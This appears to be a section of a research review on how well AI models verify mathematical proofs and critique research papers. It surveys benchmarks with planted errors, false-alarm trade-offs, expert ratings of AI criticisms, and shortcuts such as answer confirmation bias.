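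*AdvancedMathBench* reports a much weaker relation. On 31 qualifying-exam problems that appear in both halves of the benchmark, the rank correlation between proving performance and balanced F1 was only 0.21. Proving performance correlated at 0.78 with TNR and at −0.49 with TPR, so better provers tended to reject more proofs, both valid and invalid. *AdvancedMathBench* suggests that finding critical errors and constructing rigorous proofs are related abilities. That is plausible, but a stricter standard alone would also raise TNR and lower TPR. Strong provers had no advantage when the two rates were averaged. The two GPT-5.5 settings were the best provers, but they and GPT-5.2 had the three lowest averages.

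The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues tested models ranging from very weak to moderately strong, while AdvancedMathBench compares mostly frontier models on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues also found that, on hard problems, extra solving ability made little difference to how well models judged solutions. The correlations in AdvancedMathBench are also imprecise because they are based on only eleven entries, several from the same developer.

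Other evidence suggests that writing proofs and checking them are separate skills, and that a model can avoid a kind of mistake in its own proofs but miss it in another model's. Only 2 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 94 failures to prove a result were structural, and 26 were errors of reasoning. As a verifier, it overlooked 25 structural errors and 74 errors of reasoning in other models' proofs.

Pandit and colleagues also compared solving and verifying by plotting, for each problem, the share of steps that a model got right in its own solution against the share of those steps that it judged correctly afterwards. The second share was usually higher, which they take as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. This is a low bar, because a verifier that approved every step would judge only the correct steps correctly, making its two shares equal. The result shows that the models did better than that,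 but not how much easier verifying is than solving.

If a verifier has a reference proof, its own ability to solve the problem should matter less. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested this setting on 200 olympiad proofs from Luong and colleagues' collection. With a reference proof and a marking guide, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with human pass-fail decisions about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at a quarter to a hundredth of the cost. But *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* found that GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed with experts better without a reference, apparently because they had trouble following it.

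### Newer models

None of these studies covers models released since September 2026, for which the evidence is mostly individual cases. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes several involving OSVerify, a system that uses frontier models to check research papers. In one, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof that two bases studied in representation theory coincide, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors, but OSVerify found another one that invalidated it.

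OSVerify also found a mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that claimed progress on central problems. Outside experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still survived revision, so the errors were mostly recoverable in VerifierBench's terms.

These cases show that reviews by recent models can still miss a fatal error several times in a row. The developers of OSVerify selected and reported the cases, which give neither a TPR nor a TNR. A checker that objects to every paper would also have objected to all eleven preprints. To interpret an objection from OSVerify, a user would need to know how often it objects to proofs that experts consider sound.

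Some capability gains since the summer will probably improve proof checking too. It is unclear by how much, because models that are better at proving haven't reliably been better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones.

### Differences of standard

Experts disagree about how much detail a proof needs, so some verdicts that these tests count as errors may only reflect a different standard. The tests also differ in how small mistakes are graded. A proof with one small, isolated mistake scores 0.75 in QEDBench and fails. In VerifierBench, the same mistake may well count as recoverable, which would make the proof valid. In Hard2Verify, the faulty step and every step that depends on it count as incorrect.

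The objection is largely right about wrongful rejections. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs in VerifierBench, and the researchers attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness about things like conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and choices of notation. An examiner who wants every detail might agree with many of these rejections, but they are still errors for a user who wants to know whether a theorem holds.

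Wrongful acceptances are harder to explain this way. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 112 invalid proofs. Of these, 25 had structural errors, which include incomplete arguments, and 74 had reasoning errors. Some of the 74 may have contained only a leap that a lenient reader would allow, but reasoning errors also include circular arguments, false claims and miscalculations, which are unacceptable under any reasonable standard. The experts had also separated fatal errors from recoverable ones.

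Disagreement among human markers also sets a rough limit on how closely a verifier can match their labels. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* cites about 90.4% agreement between human markers on pass-fail decisions in competitions. If two markers make independent mistakes at the same rate e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which equals 0.096 when e is about 0.05. A perfect verifier would then match a single marker's labels about 95% of the time. Markers may disagree more on university-level proofs than on competition problems with detailed marking schemes, but the disagreement would have to be several times greater to explain verifiers that accept between a quarter and three fifths of the invalid proofs.

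Telling a verifier which standard to apply has had mixed results. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking guide that penalized using advanced theorems without deriving them, its marks fell only slightly, and their correlation with the experts' marks barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. Ma and colleagues had more success with marking schemes that assign points to particular steps, which made their models less generous and more accurate. A general request for rigour may therefore help less than a list of what the particular proof has to establish.

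Making a verifier stricter can just replace one kind of error with the other. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes an evaluation pipeline for research-level number theory proofs. On proofs written in ordinary prose, the pipeline cut false positives from 7.1% to 4.9%, but the judges also rejected more correct proofs, and their overall agreement with the reference verdicts didn't improve.

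A tester can separate a verifier's strictness from its ability to tell valid proofs from invalid ones by recording whether each proof's worst flaw is fatal, recoverable or just a missing detail. The TNR on proofs with fatal errors and the TPR on complete proofs then measure that ability on cases where experts would seldom disagree. The acceptance rate on the proofs in between shows how strict the verifier is, and the user can decide whether that strictness suits the purpose.

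## How well AI reviewers find faulty reasoning in research papers

A research paper's argument usually runs from measurements to general claims, and its parts may be many pages apart. Few papers have anything like a reference solution, so developers have mostly tested AI reviewers by comparing them with human reviewers.

### Agreement with human reviewers

Common tests of an AI reviewer check whether it accepts the papers that a conference accepted, or whether its scores are close to the human scores. Both treat the human judgment as correct, although human reviewers often disagree. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, twice had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. In 2014, one committee rejected 49.5% of the papers that the other accepted, and in 2021 the figure was 50.6%, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*.

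These figures imply a rough benchmark of 0.67 for balanced accuracy (the mean of TPR and TNR). Suppose two committees each accept a quarter of a conference's submissions, and the second accepts half of the papers that the first accepted. If the first committee's decisions count as correct, the second has a TPR of 0.5. The rest of its acceptances, 12.5% of all submissions, come from the 75% that the first committee rejected, so its FPR is 1/6 and its TNR is 5/6.

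An AI reviewer with a balanced accuracy of two thirds thus agrees with a committee about as well as a second committee would. This agreement doesn't show that either the AI or the committees can detect invalid reasoning, because committees reject sound papers for being unoriginal or unclear and accept flawed papers when nobody notices the flaw. In *BadScientist* (2025), AI reviewers accepted many fabricated papers even when their threshold was chosen to match a conference's acceptance rate.

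Agreement between AI and human scores can also be very low. *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from three reviewing methods, all using GPT-5, with human scores for 50 submissions to the AI conference ICLR. The rank correlations were between 0.08 and 0.14, too low to distinguish from zero with only 50 papers. Some AI reviewers, including the one Biswas and colleagues describe, give no score, so a test of them has to examine their criticisms.

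### Breaking the chain from results to findings

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether AI reviewers notice when a paper's claims no longer follow from its evidence. They describe a paper's reasoning as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the findings that the paper presents as its contribution. A finding is sound only if all the conclusions it rests on are sound and together support it, and the same is true of each conclusion and its results. Judging the method requires outside knowledge of good practice, but a careful reader can mostly check the later steps using only the paper.

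The test papers came from AI and language-processing conferences that had accepted them. GPT-4o-mini extracted the chain of reasoning from each paper and then damaged it in up to three ways, each in a separate version:

- It changed a finding so that the conclusions no longer supported it, by turning a correlation into a cause, reversing cause and effect, or removing a condition.
- It added an invented result to a conclusion. One paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy, and the altered version also mentioned a 7% gain that no experiment supported.
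- It weakened or negated a result but kept the conclusion. In one paper, it lowered a consistency score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807.

Other versions contained only neutral edits, which switched sentences between active and passive voice, switched between American and British spelling, added small language mistakes, or rearranged the layout. There were 391 damaged versions and 540 neutral ones, made from 133 papers.

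Three postgraduate researchers checked a sample based on ten papers. They judged that 90.2% of the edits meant to damage a paper did compromise its soundness, and that 79.4% were minimal. However, they agreed only weakly on which edits compromised soundness, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some edits were debatable, such as adding the word "significant" to a claim, so a few of the edited papers may have been acceptable, which would slightly reduce the measured effect.

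Twelve AI reviewers then reviewed the original papers and the altered versions. Nine were made by prompting five general models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, two DeepSeek models and Phi-4) to review papers, most of them with two different prompts. One was a multi-agent system, and the other two were models trained on human reviews.

Dycke and Gurevych measured how each review of an altered version differed from the same reviewer's review of the original. They used the number of soundness-related aspects the review discussed, the share of its statements that were positive, and the overall score. A good reviewer should discuss soundness more, praise less and give a lower score when the reasoning is damaged, but change little after a neutral edit. For each reviewer and measure, they fitted a mixed-effects model, which has roughly this form:

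change in review = a + b × damaged + paper effect + noise

Here "damaged" is 1 for a damaging edit and 0 for a neutral one. The paper effect accounts for the original review that all versions of a paper share, which would shift all their differences together if it were unusually harsh. The coefficient b is the average extra change from damaging the reasoning, compared with a neutral edit.

After correction for multiple testing, b did not differ significantly from zero in any of the 36 tests. Before the correction, two p-values were below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce.

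To check that the measures worked, Dycke and Gurevych simulated an ideal reviewer. It reworded GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper. For damaged versions, it also added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. This reviewer reacted significantly on all three measures. On average, its reactions to damaging edits differed from its reactions to neutral edits by 1.7 standard deviations, with the standard deviation calculated from the neutral edits. The largest difference for a real reviewer was 0.13 standard deviations.

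### What an average effect can miss

An error's average effect on a review is roughly the share of errors the reviewer detects multiplied by how much each detection changes the review. If a reviewer catches one error in ten and reviews the other nine papers as it would have without the errors, the average effect will be small, even if it describes the one error perfectly.

With 391 damaged and 540 neutral versions, the test would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13 to 0.19 standard deviations, depending on how much of the variation comes from the shared original review. This range doesn't include the correction for multiple tests, which makes detection harder. If a reviewer caught 10% of the errors and each caught error changed a measure by one standard deviation, the average difference would be 0.1 standard deviations, which the test could easily miss.

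The simulation shows that the measures respond to a reviewer that catches every error and whose reviews are otherwise unusually stable, but not that they would reveal a modest detection rate among the greater variation in real reviews. The simulated reviewer's reviews of original and neutrally edited papers shared 96% of their statements on average, compared with 27% to 57% for the real reviewers. The measures may also stay the same when a real reviewer catches an error, if the new criticism replaces another criticism about soundness.

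The estimated reactions were tiny as well as statistically insignificant. Dycke and Gurevych's ranking ignores the direction of each reaction, so noise alone would give a reviewer a score of roughly 0.04 to 0.05 standard deviations. The middle of the ranking is at 0.05, so the order of the twelve reviewers is mostly noise, and there is no sign that the test narrowly missed a large reaction.

The evidence suggests that these reviewers reacted rarely or weakly to faulty reasoning, though they may have detected some of it. Damaging a paper's reasoning hardly changed its average score, which is discouraging for an editor who relies on the score. But the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the researchers removed appendices and cut papers that were too long for a model.

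### Counting detections one by one

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) reused 115 of the papers and checked whether the review of each damaged version mentioned the inserted error. With three damaged versions per paper, there were 345 chances to detect an error. GPT-5.4 nano compared the weaknesses in each review with a description of the error and counted a detection only when its confidence was high.

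Their own reviewer, ProReviewer, is a model with 8 billion parameters. It reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims to verify, open questions and notes. Each strength or weakness in its final review must cite entries in the log. The table compares it with six other methods. AI-Scientist-v2, AgentReview and TreeReview used a model with 397 billion parameters, and the other three used one with 8 billion. The first four columns give the percentage of errors detected.

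| Reviewer | Altered finding | Altered result | Altered conclusion | All errors | Score agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | 24 | 29 | 27 | 27 | 0.88 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 9 | 26 | 27 | 21 | 0.83 |
| TreeReview | 10 | 20 | 26 | 19 | 0.80 |
| ReviewRL | 12 | 16 | 22 | 17 | 0.89 |
| AgentReview | 10 | 16 | 20 | 15 | 0.78 |
| DeepReview | 3 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 0.85 |
| CycleReviewer | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.84 |

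Score agreement was measured on a separate set of 1,000 ICLR papers. It is one minus the average gap between the AI score and the mean human score, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the nine-point score range. CycleReviewer and AI-Scientist-v2 both came within about 1.5 points of the human mean on average, but AI-Scientist-v2 detected ten times as many errors as CycleReviewer, which missed nearly every inserted flaw.

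These detection rates are compatible with the earlier null result. Both studies tested TreeReview and DeepReview, though with different underlying models. DeepReview's 5% detection rate is far too low for a test of average effects to pick up reliably. TreeReview's 19% rate came from a much larger and newer model than the GPT-4o-mini it used in the earlier study. Fang and colleagues also counted an error as detected if the review mentioned it, and a mention needn't lower the score or add to the number of comments about soundness.

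The 27% may be somewhat too high. When people checked a sample of 50 decisions, 88% of the detections GPT-5.4 nano reported were real. The model sometimes counted a vague request to discuss how far the results generalize as a detection of a specific unsupported claim. The rates also come only from damaged papers. A reviewer that routinely complains about overclaiming will sometimes match an inserted overclaim by luck, even though it would have made the same complaint about the original paper.

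Fang and colleagues examined 150 errors that ProReviewer's reviews had missed, 50 of each of three kinds. For about half of the altered results it missed, the model hadn't checked the changed number against the relevant table or figure. Reversals of cause and effect were especially hard to catch. They made up 12 of the 50 missed errors in findings, and the reviews alluded vaguely to only three of them.

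ProReviewer often detected altered conclusions but left them out of its final review. In 44% of the cases missing from the review, the log recorded the inconsistency, but the review listed other weaknesses instead. Adding these to the 27% that the review included suggests that ProReviewer detected about 59% of the altered conclusions (0.27 + 0.44 × 0.73). A test based only on the final review may therefore greatly underestimate how many errors an AI reviewer detects.

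### Later tests with planted errors

Reported detection rates are much higher in other tests. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) produced 713 flawed versions of papers from the AI conference ICML, each with one error that undermines a central claim. They asked five models to list up to ten passages containing errors, most serious first. Tu and colleagues planted more than ten errors in each of 220 papers and set no limit on how many problems models could report. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tests OpenAIReview, an AI reviewing system that can use different models, and *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors in ten papers.

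| Test | Flawed papers | Best reviewer | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 345 versions, one error each | ProReviewer | 27% |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 versions, one error each | GPT-5, up to ten passages | 39% |
| Tu and colleagues | 46 papers, over ten errors each | GPT-5, one pass | 51% |
| Tu and colleagues | 46 papers, over ten errors each | GPT-5, section by section | 62% |
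| *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* | 10 papers, 100 errors in all | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | 24 papers | GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview | 72% |

The two highest rates come from GPT-5.5, the newest model in the table, so better models probably explain part of the rise. The reviewing system may matter too. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors with a simple prompt and 71.6% with OpenAIReview, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. But the tests differ too much for the table to show how fast AI reviewers are improving.

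One difference is how the researchers selected the errors. Xi and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert errors, then discarded every error that a fresh copy of the same model found. Only 7% of GPT-5's 9,154 errors passed this and the other filters, compared with 39% of Gemini's. Human checkers confirmed that 97% of a sample of GPT-5's remaining errors and 90% of a sample of Gemini's were real. GPT-5's 39% success rate is therefore for errors that either GPT-5 or Gemini had already missed. It would presumably have found many more of the errors that the researchers removed.

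Detection rates also depend on the kind of error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reviewed papers in astrophysics and machine learning. It found 87% to 91% of the planted numerical errors and about 71% of the mathematical ones. It found 27% of the citation errors in one field and 60% in the other. Stanford's Agentic Reviewer, which reviewed only the astrophysics papers, found 53% of the numerical errors and 9% of the citation errors. Some of the differences between tests may therefore come from the mix of errors in each.

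Tu and colleagues found that exaggerated claims were generally harder to detect than contradictions, flaws in the logic of a method, or missing ethical disclosures. Similarly, the methods Fang and colleagues tested had low detection rates for altered findings, many of which had been edited to claim more than the evidence supported. Dycke and Gurevych suggest that some earlier tests were easier because finding their errors mainly required background knowledge. A model can spot a mistake in a standard formula by recalling the correct version, but recall isn't enough to tell whether a new paper's experiments support its conclusions.

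The studies also differ in what counts as finding an error. Xi and colleagues counted an error as found if a passage the model listed overlapped with the text the error affected, even if the model didn't explain what was wrong. Fang and colleagues were stricter in this respect, because they required the model to state a weakness that identified the error.

### More guesses, more false alarms

GPT-5 found 19.2% of the planted errors in *FLAWS* with its first three passages and 39.1% with ten. If GPT-5 always listed as many passages as it was allowed, a person checking them would read about 16 passages per planted error found with a limit of three, and about 26 with a limit of ten. Some of the other passages may contain real problems that were already in the paper, but Xi and colleagues didn't assess them.

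Tu and colleagues measured this trade-off on 1,209 single sections of papers, averaging 1.11 planted errors each. They first asked each model for only its most confident finding, then let it report all its findings. In the table, coverage is the percentage of planted errors found, and precision is the percentage of findings that match a planted error.

| Model | Coverage, one finding | Precision, one finding | Coverage, no limit | Precision, no limit |
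|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.0 | 53.8 | 75.4 | 27.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.8 | 51.0 | 82.0 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.0 | 32.3 | 67.1 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 52.3 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 63.1 |

Without a limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the most planted errors, but only one in five of its findings matched a planted error. The small Qwen model was more selective because Tu and colleagues had trained it on similar planted errors and rewarded it for precise, short answers. Training can therefore make a reviewer more selective, but this result doesn't show that the model would be equally selective when the errors are authors' own mistakes.

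Precision in this test is a lower limit, since an unmatched finding may be a genuine flaw in the original paper, and only someone who knows the subject can tell by reading it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* describes an AI judge that automates this check by deciding whether each criticism is correct, significant and well supported. OpenAIReview with Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 18.6 criticisms per paper, and 57.6% met all three conditions. The researchers' own system with GPT-5.4 made an average of 7.4, and 95.5% met them. Both systems raised a little over 40% of the good criticisms that human reviewers had made. More criticisms therefore don't guarantee better coverage, though the systems' different models may explain part of the difference.

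*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* also ranks papers by how many comments a reviewer makes. In pairs of papers that differed in quality according to outside indicators, GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview made more comments on the weaker paper 83% of the time. The paper calls this "a coarse metric" because a short review may identify a single fatal flaw. The metric also compares whole papers, so a reviewer can do well by responding to poor writing or missing experiments without finding any invalid step.

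Reviewer3, a commercial system, ranked 80% of the pairs correctly, almost as many as GPT-5.5. But in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, it found only 30 of the 100 planted errors, the fewest of any system, while GPT-5.5 found 71. Although the two tests used different papers, a gap this large suggests that success at ranking papers by comment count is a poor predictor of how many specific errors a reviewer will find.

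Tu and colleagues had AI reviewers score both the original papers and versions with more than ten planted errors. They compared a plain reviewing method with one that first searches for errors and then revises the review. The table gives average overall scores out of 10, using the versions in which GPT-5 planted the errors.

| Reviewer | Original papers | Corrupted papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
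| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain | 8.20 | 7.78 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with error search | 6.81 | 6.31 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5, plain | 7.27 | 6.63 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5, with error search | 6.93 | 6.45 | 0.48 |

All four reviewers gave the corrupted papers lower scores on average, unlike the reviewers in Dycke and Gurevych's study, but these papers contained many more errors. If the effects of the errors add up, GPT-5's drop of 0.64 points is about 0.06 points per error, which would be very hard to detect in a test that plants one error at a time. Tu and colleagues also didn't include neutral edits for comparison, so some of the drop may be a reaction to clumsy rewriting.

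They describe the reviews with the error search as stricter and more discriminating. The average scores clearly support "stricter". For Gemini, the search lowered the scores of original papers by 1.39 points and widened the difference by only 0.08. For GPT-5, the difference shrank. The averages don't show whether the search improved discrimination on single papers, because that depends on how much the scores vary.

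A tester who has the original papers can measure false alarms for each planted error. The AI reviewer reviews both the original and the copy with the error, and a judge checks whether each review objects to that error. Suppose the reviewer raises the objection in 70% of the altered papers and 20% of the originals. The planted errors then account for about 50 percentage points of the detections, and the reviewer would have raised the other 20 anyway. Without the originals, the tester couldn't distinguish this reviewer from one that raises the objection in 70% of both versions.

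### What scientists thought of individual criticisms

Planted errors may not resemble the problems that matter most in real papers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists instead spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the papers' human reviewers and from three AI reviewers, which could also search the web and read the supplementary files and code.

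A scientist in the relevant field decided whether each criticism was correct. The scientist then rated the significance of correct criticisms from 0 to 2, and rated the evidence for those that were at least marginally significant. The last column shows the percentage of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

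| Reviewer | Correct, % | Significance, 0–2 | Enough evidence, % | Good on all three, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3 | 1.39 | 92.2 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 1.61 | 97.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7 | 1.53 | 96.5 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9 | 1.56 | 89.5 | 50.2 |
| Worst human | 79.1 | 1.30 | 89.7 | 36.2 |

The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more significant. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 was significantly better than the best humans, and the other two AI reviewers were about as good as them. The format may have helped the AI reviewers by leading them to leave out minor points, since they could make at most five criticisms, while human reviews contained almost nine on average.

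Even a fairly low error rate affects many reviews. If 13.8% of GPT-5.2's criticisms are incorrect and the mistakes are independent, a review with five criticisms has a 52% chance of containing at least one incorrect one (1 − 0.862⁵). A human review with nine criticisms, each 92.3% likely to be correct, has about the same chance. An editor therefore shouldn't reject a paper just because a human or AI reviewer has raised an objection.

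Experts also disagreed about some criticisms. Two scientists independently rated 908 of them and agreed on whether they were correct 85.8% of the time. Both scientists called most criticisms correct, so most of that agreement would be expected by chance, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.28.

The scientists' most common complaint about the AI reviewers' mistakes, made in 54 comments, was that the AI didn't know what was normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis, but the expert explained that CERN keeps such material internal and doesn't expect authors to share it. In another 37 comments, the scientists said the AI had called information missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 claimed that a paper on air pollution hadn't corrected a known bias in climate models,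 but the paper described the correction and gave its equation.

The AI reviewers were often better at laborious checks. Scientists praised their statistical and methodological scrutiny in 45 comments and their inspection of code in 28. When reviewing a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared the main equation with the algorithm and the code, and found that readers couldn't tell which version the researchers had used. The expert was impressed and admitted to rarely checking code because it takes so long. Another 15 comments praised the AI reviewers for finding inconsistencies between sections, which the older AI reviewers in Dycke and Gurevych's study seldom reacted to.

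About 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and 81.8% of these were correct. Human reviews are incomplete, since one human reviewer raised only 25.8% of another's criticisms, about the same as the 27.1% that a single AI reviewer raised. The study covers only criticisms that people or models made, so it can't count the flaws that everyone missed.

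## Finding out what a verdict rests on

A verifier can reach the right verdict without checking an argument's steps. It may solve the problem itself and accept any argument with the same answer, or accept whatever reads smoothly. It may also recognize the problem from its training data and fill in what the argument leaves out. These shortcuts work on most test sets because right answers, good prose and valid reasoning tend to occur together. To expose a shortcut, a tester needs arguments that have the feature it relies on but are invalid, or that lack the feature but are valid.

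| Shortcut | Test that exposes it | Sign of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem and comparing answers | Invalid reasoning with a right final answer | The verifier accepts it |
| Trusting fluent prose | Valid arguments in clumsy prose and invalid ones in fluent prose | The verdict follows the prose |
| Recognizing the problem | The same argument after a change to the problem that makes it invalid | The verdict stays the same |

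In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran a crude version of the last test on reward models, which are trained to score responses. Deleting the problem statement barely changed the scores, while altering numbers in the solution or disrupting its flow changed them a lot. A model that gives nearly the same score without the problem is probably scoring the solution's internal consistency rather than whether it solves the problem.

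### Right answers with invalid reasoning

The most direct test of answer-checking comes from Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They took grade-school word problems and competition problems with correct worked solutions, and introduced flaws that left the final answer unchanged. The resulting set, called VAIR (valid answer, invalid reasoning), has 1,001 items with four kinds of flaw in roughly equal numbers:

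- **Missing premise.** They deleted a fact from the problem and left the solution alone. For example, the problem no longer says that a class has 24 students, but the solution still starts from 24.
- **Missing step.** They deleted an essential step from the solution. In one item, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution works out that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then concludes that the stops are 25 miles apart without subtracting the 15.
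- **Shuffled steps.** They put the steps in random order, so that the solution uses numbers before calculating them.
- **Circular reasoning.** A language model wrote a pompous solution that merely asserts the answer. One declares the number of trucks in a toy collection to be "axiomatically mandated to be 20".

Two control sets cover 861 problems each. One pairs its problems with valid solutions, and the other with solutions that contain a mistake and end in a wrong answer. A verifier that only checks answers should do well on both controls and badly on VAIR.

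Nine reasoning models attempted the problems and graded solutions from 0 to 3, with six graded examples to guide them. Any grade below 3 counted as a rejection. Every model solved at least 94.7% of the problems. The models accepted between 90.5% and 96.6% of the valid solutions and at most 2.6% of the solutions with wrong answers, but they did much worse on VAIR.

| Model | VAIR solutions rejected, % |
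|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | between 53.7 and 78.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5 | 51.6 |
| o1 | 25.2 |

o1 has the largest drop from solving problems to judging VAIR solutions, at 73 percentage points. An often-quoted figure of 49 points comes from the first version of the paper, in which Sun and colleagues tested only six models and GPT-5.4 scored lowest, at 47.9%.

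The models caught most of the circular solutions, but many missed shuffled steps and all did poorly on missing steps. Some of these misses reflect different standards. Many teachers would accept the missing subtraction in the cyclist problem, and the grading instructions contained no example of a missing step, only a general warning about logical leaps. Whether shuffled steps should lower the grade is also debatable, since a reader can put them back in order, but the instructions included a shuffled solution with a grade of 1. A model that gave full marks to a shuffled solution therefore did not follow an explicit rule.

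Process reward models, which are trained to score single steps, had the same weakness. The best one Sun and colleagues tested rejected 67.8% of the VAIR solutions and accepted only 79.3% of the valid ones. Sun and colleagues suspect that the training labels are the cause. Developers often label a step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can recover from a bad step and still reach the right answer, so the bad step can get a good label.

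### The comparison with people

Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 American adults, who each solved three grade-school problems and graded nine solutions. They solved 80.8% of the problems and rejected 74.5% of the VAIR solutions, a gap of only 6.3 points. They were close to chance at detecting missing steps.

Balanced accuracy is a fairer way to compare people with models than the size of the drop, because someone who solves 81% of the problems has less room to drop than a model that solves nearly all of them. The participants accepted 83.1% of the valid solutions, so their balanced accuracy on right-answer solutions was 79%. The published ranges imply at least 87% for Claude Fable 5 and at least 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but at most 74% for GPT-5 and at most 61% for o1. The best models therefore judged these solutions better than the participants did, even though the models' set also included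 harder problems.

The solutions in the wrong-answer control contain different mistakes from the VAIR solutions, and those mistakes may be easier to catch whatever the final answer is. To isolate the effect of the answer, a tester has to keep the flawed reasoning and change only the answer. Sun and colleagues did rule out another explanation, that the models recognized the wrong solutions by their writing style. They generated 240 new wrong solutions in the style of the valid ones, and five models still rejected between 89% and almost 100% of them.

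### What models write before a verdict

Sun and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify the thinking that reasoning models write out before they answer. It recorded whether the verifier solved the problem first or followed the solution line by line, and whether it missed the flaw, explained it away or penalized it. On many VAIR solutions, the verifier worked out the answer, confirmed that the solution's answer matched, and accepted the flawed steps. Sun and colleagues call this pattern answer confirmation bias. For example, DeepSeek R1 noticed that the cyclist's solution never mentioned the 15 miles, but assumed that the student had subtracted them mentally and gave full marks. Models rarely explained flaws away when the final answer was wrong.

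The classifications are rough. Haiku agreed with human labels on about three quarters of 100 examples, and it classified the verifier as solving the problem first in 47 of them, compared with 38 for the human labels. Its instructions also defined solving first to include glossing over the student's steps, so the category includes that failure by definition.

One published example is also questionable. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to the solution about the trucks, and Haiku classified this as explaining a flaw away. But the solution, despite its jargon, does say that 20 plus twice 20 is 60, which is true and enough to confirm the answer.

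Written reasoning may also omit what influenced the verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six older models choose between two answers to the same question and explain their choice. They added invented labels dating one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025. On factual questions, swapping the labels changed by 30 percentage points how often GPT-4o chose the first answer, yet its explanations never mentioned the dates. When Claude 3 Haiku judged creative writing, the change was 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates either. A verifier's explanation can therefore show that it noticed a flaw, but not that the flaw decided the verdict.

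### What linear probes find

Researchers can use hidden-state probes to look for information that a model doesn't write down. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the model's activations (the numbers its layers produce as it processes text) to predict a property of the text, such as whether its reasoning is valid. If the probe predicts that property well on new examples, the activations contain information related to it.

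Sun and colleagues probed four open models, because the developers of closed models don't give access to activations. They trained each probe on valid solutions that the model had accepted and VAIR solutions that it had rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe correctly classified 89% of new solutions of these two kinds, but less than half of the VAIR solutions that the model had wrongly accepted. They also applied the probe at ten points while the model was reasoning. For the wrongly accepted solutions, the probe's estimated probability that a solution's reasoning was valid started near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. They conclude that a right answer can override the model's internal representation of invalid reasoning.

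A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of validity, much as the early probes that Bulut tested had learned to predict a problem's difficulty. The training data couldn't separate the two, because the model had accepted every valid solution in it and rejected every invalid one. A probe that predicts the verdict would fail on exactly the solutions that fooled the model, and its estimate for them would move towards "valid" as the model approached its decision. Sun and colleagues checked that a probe trained on random labels performs at chance, but this doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

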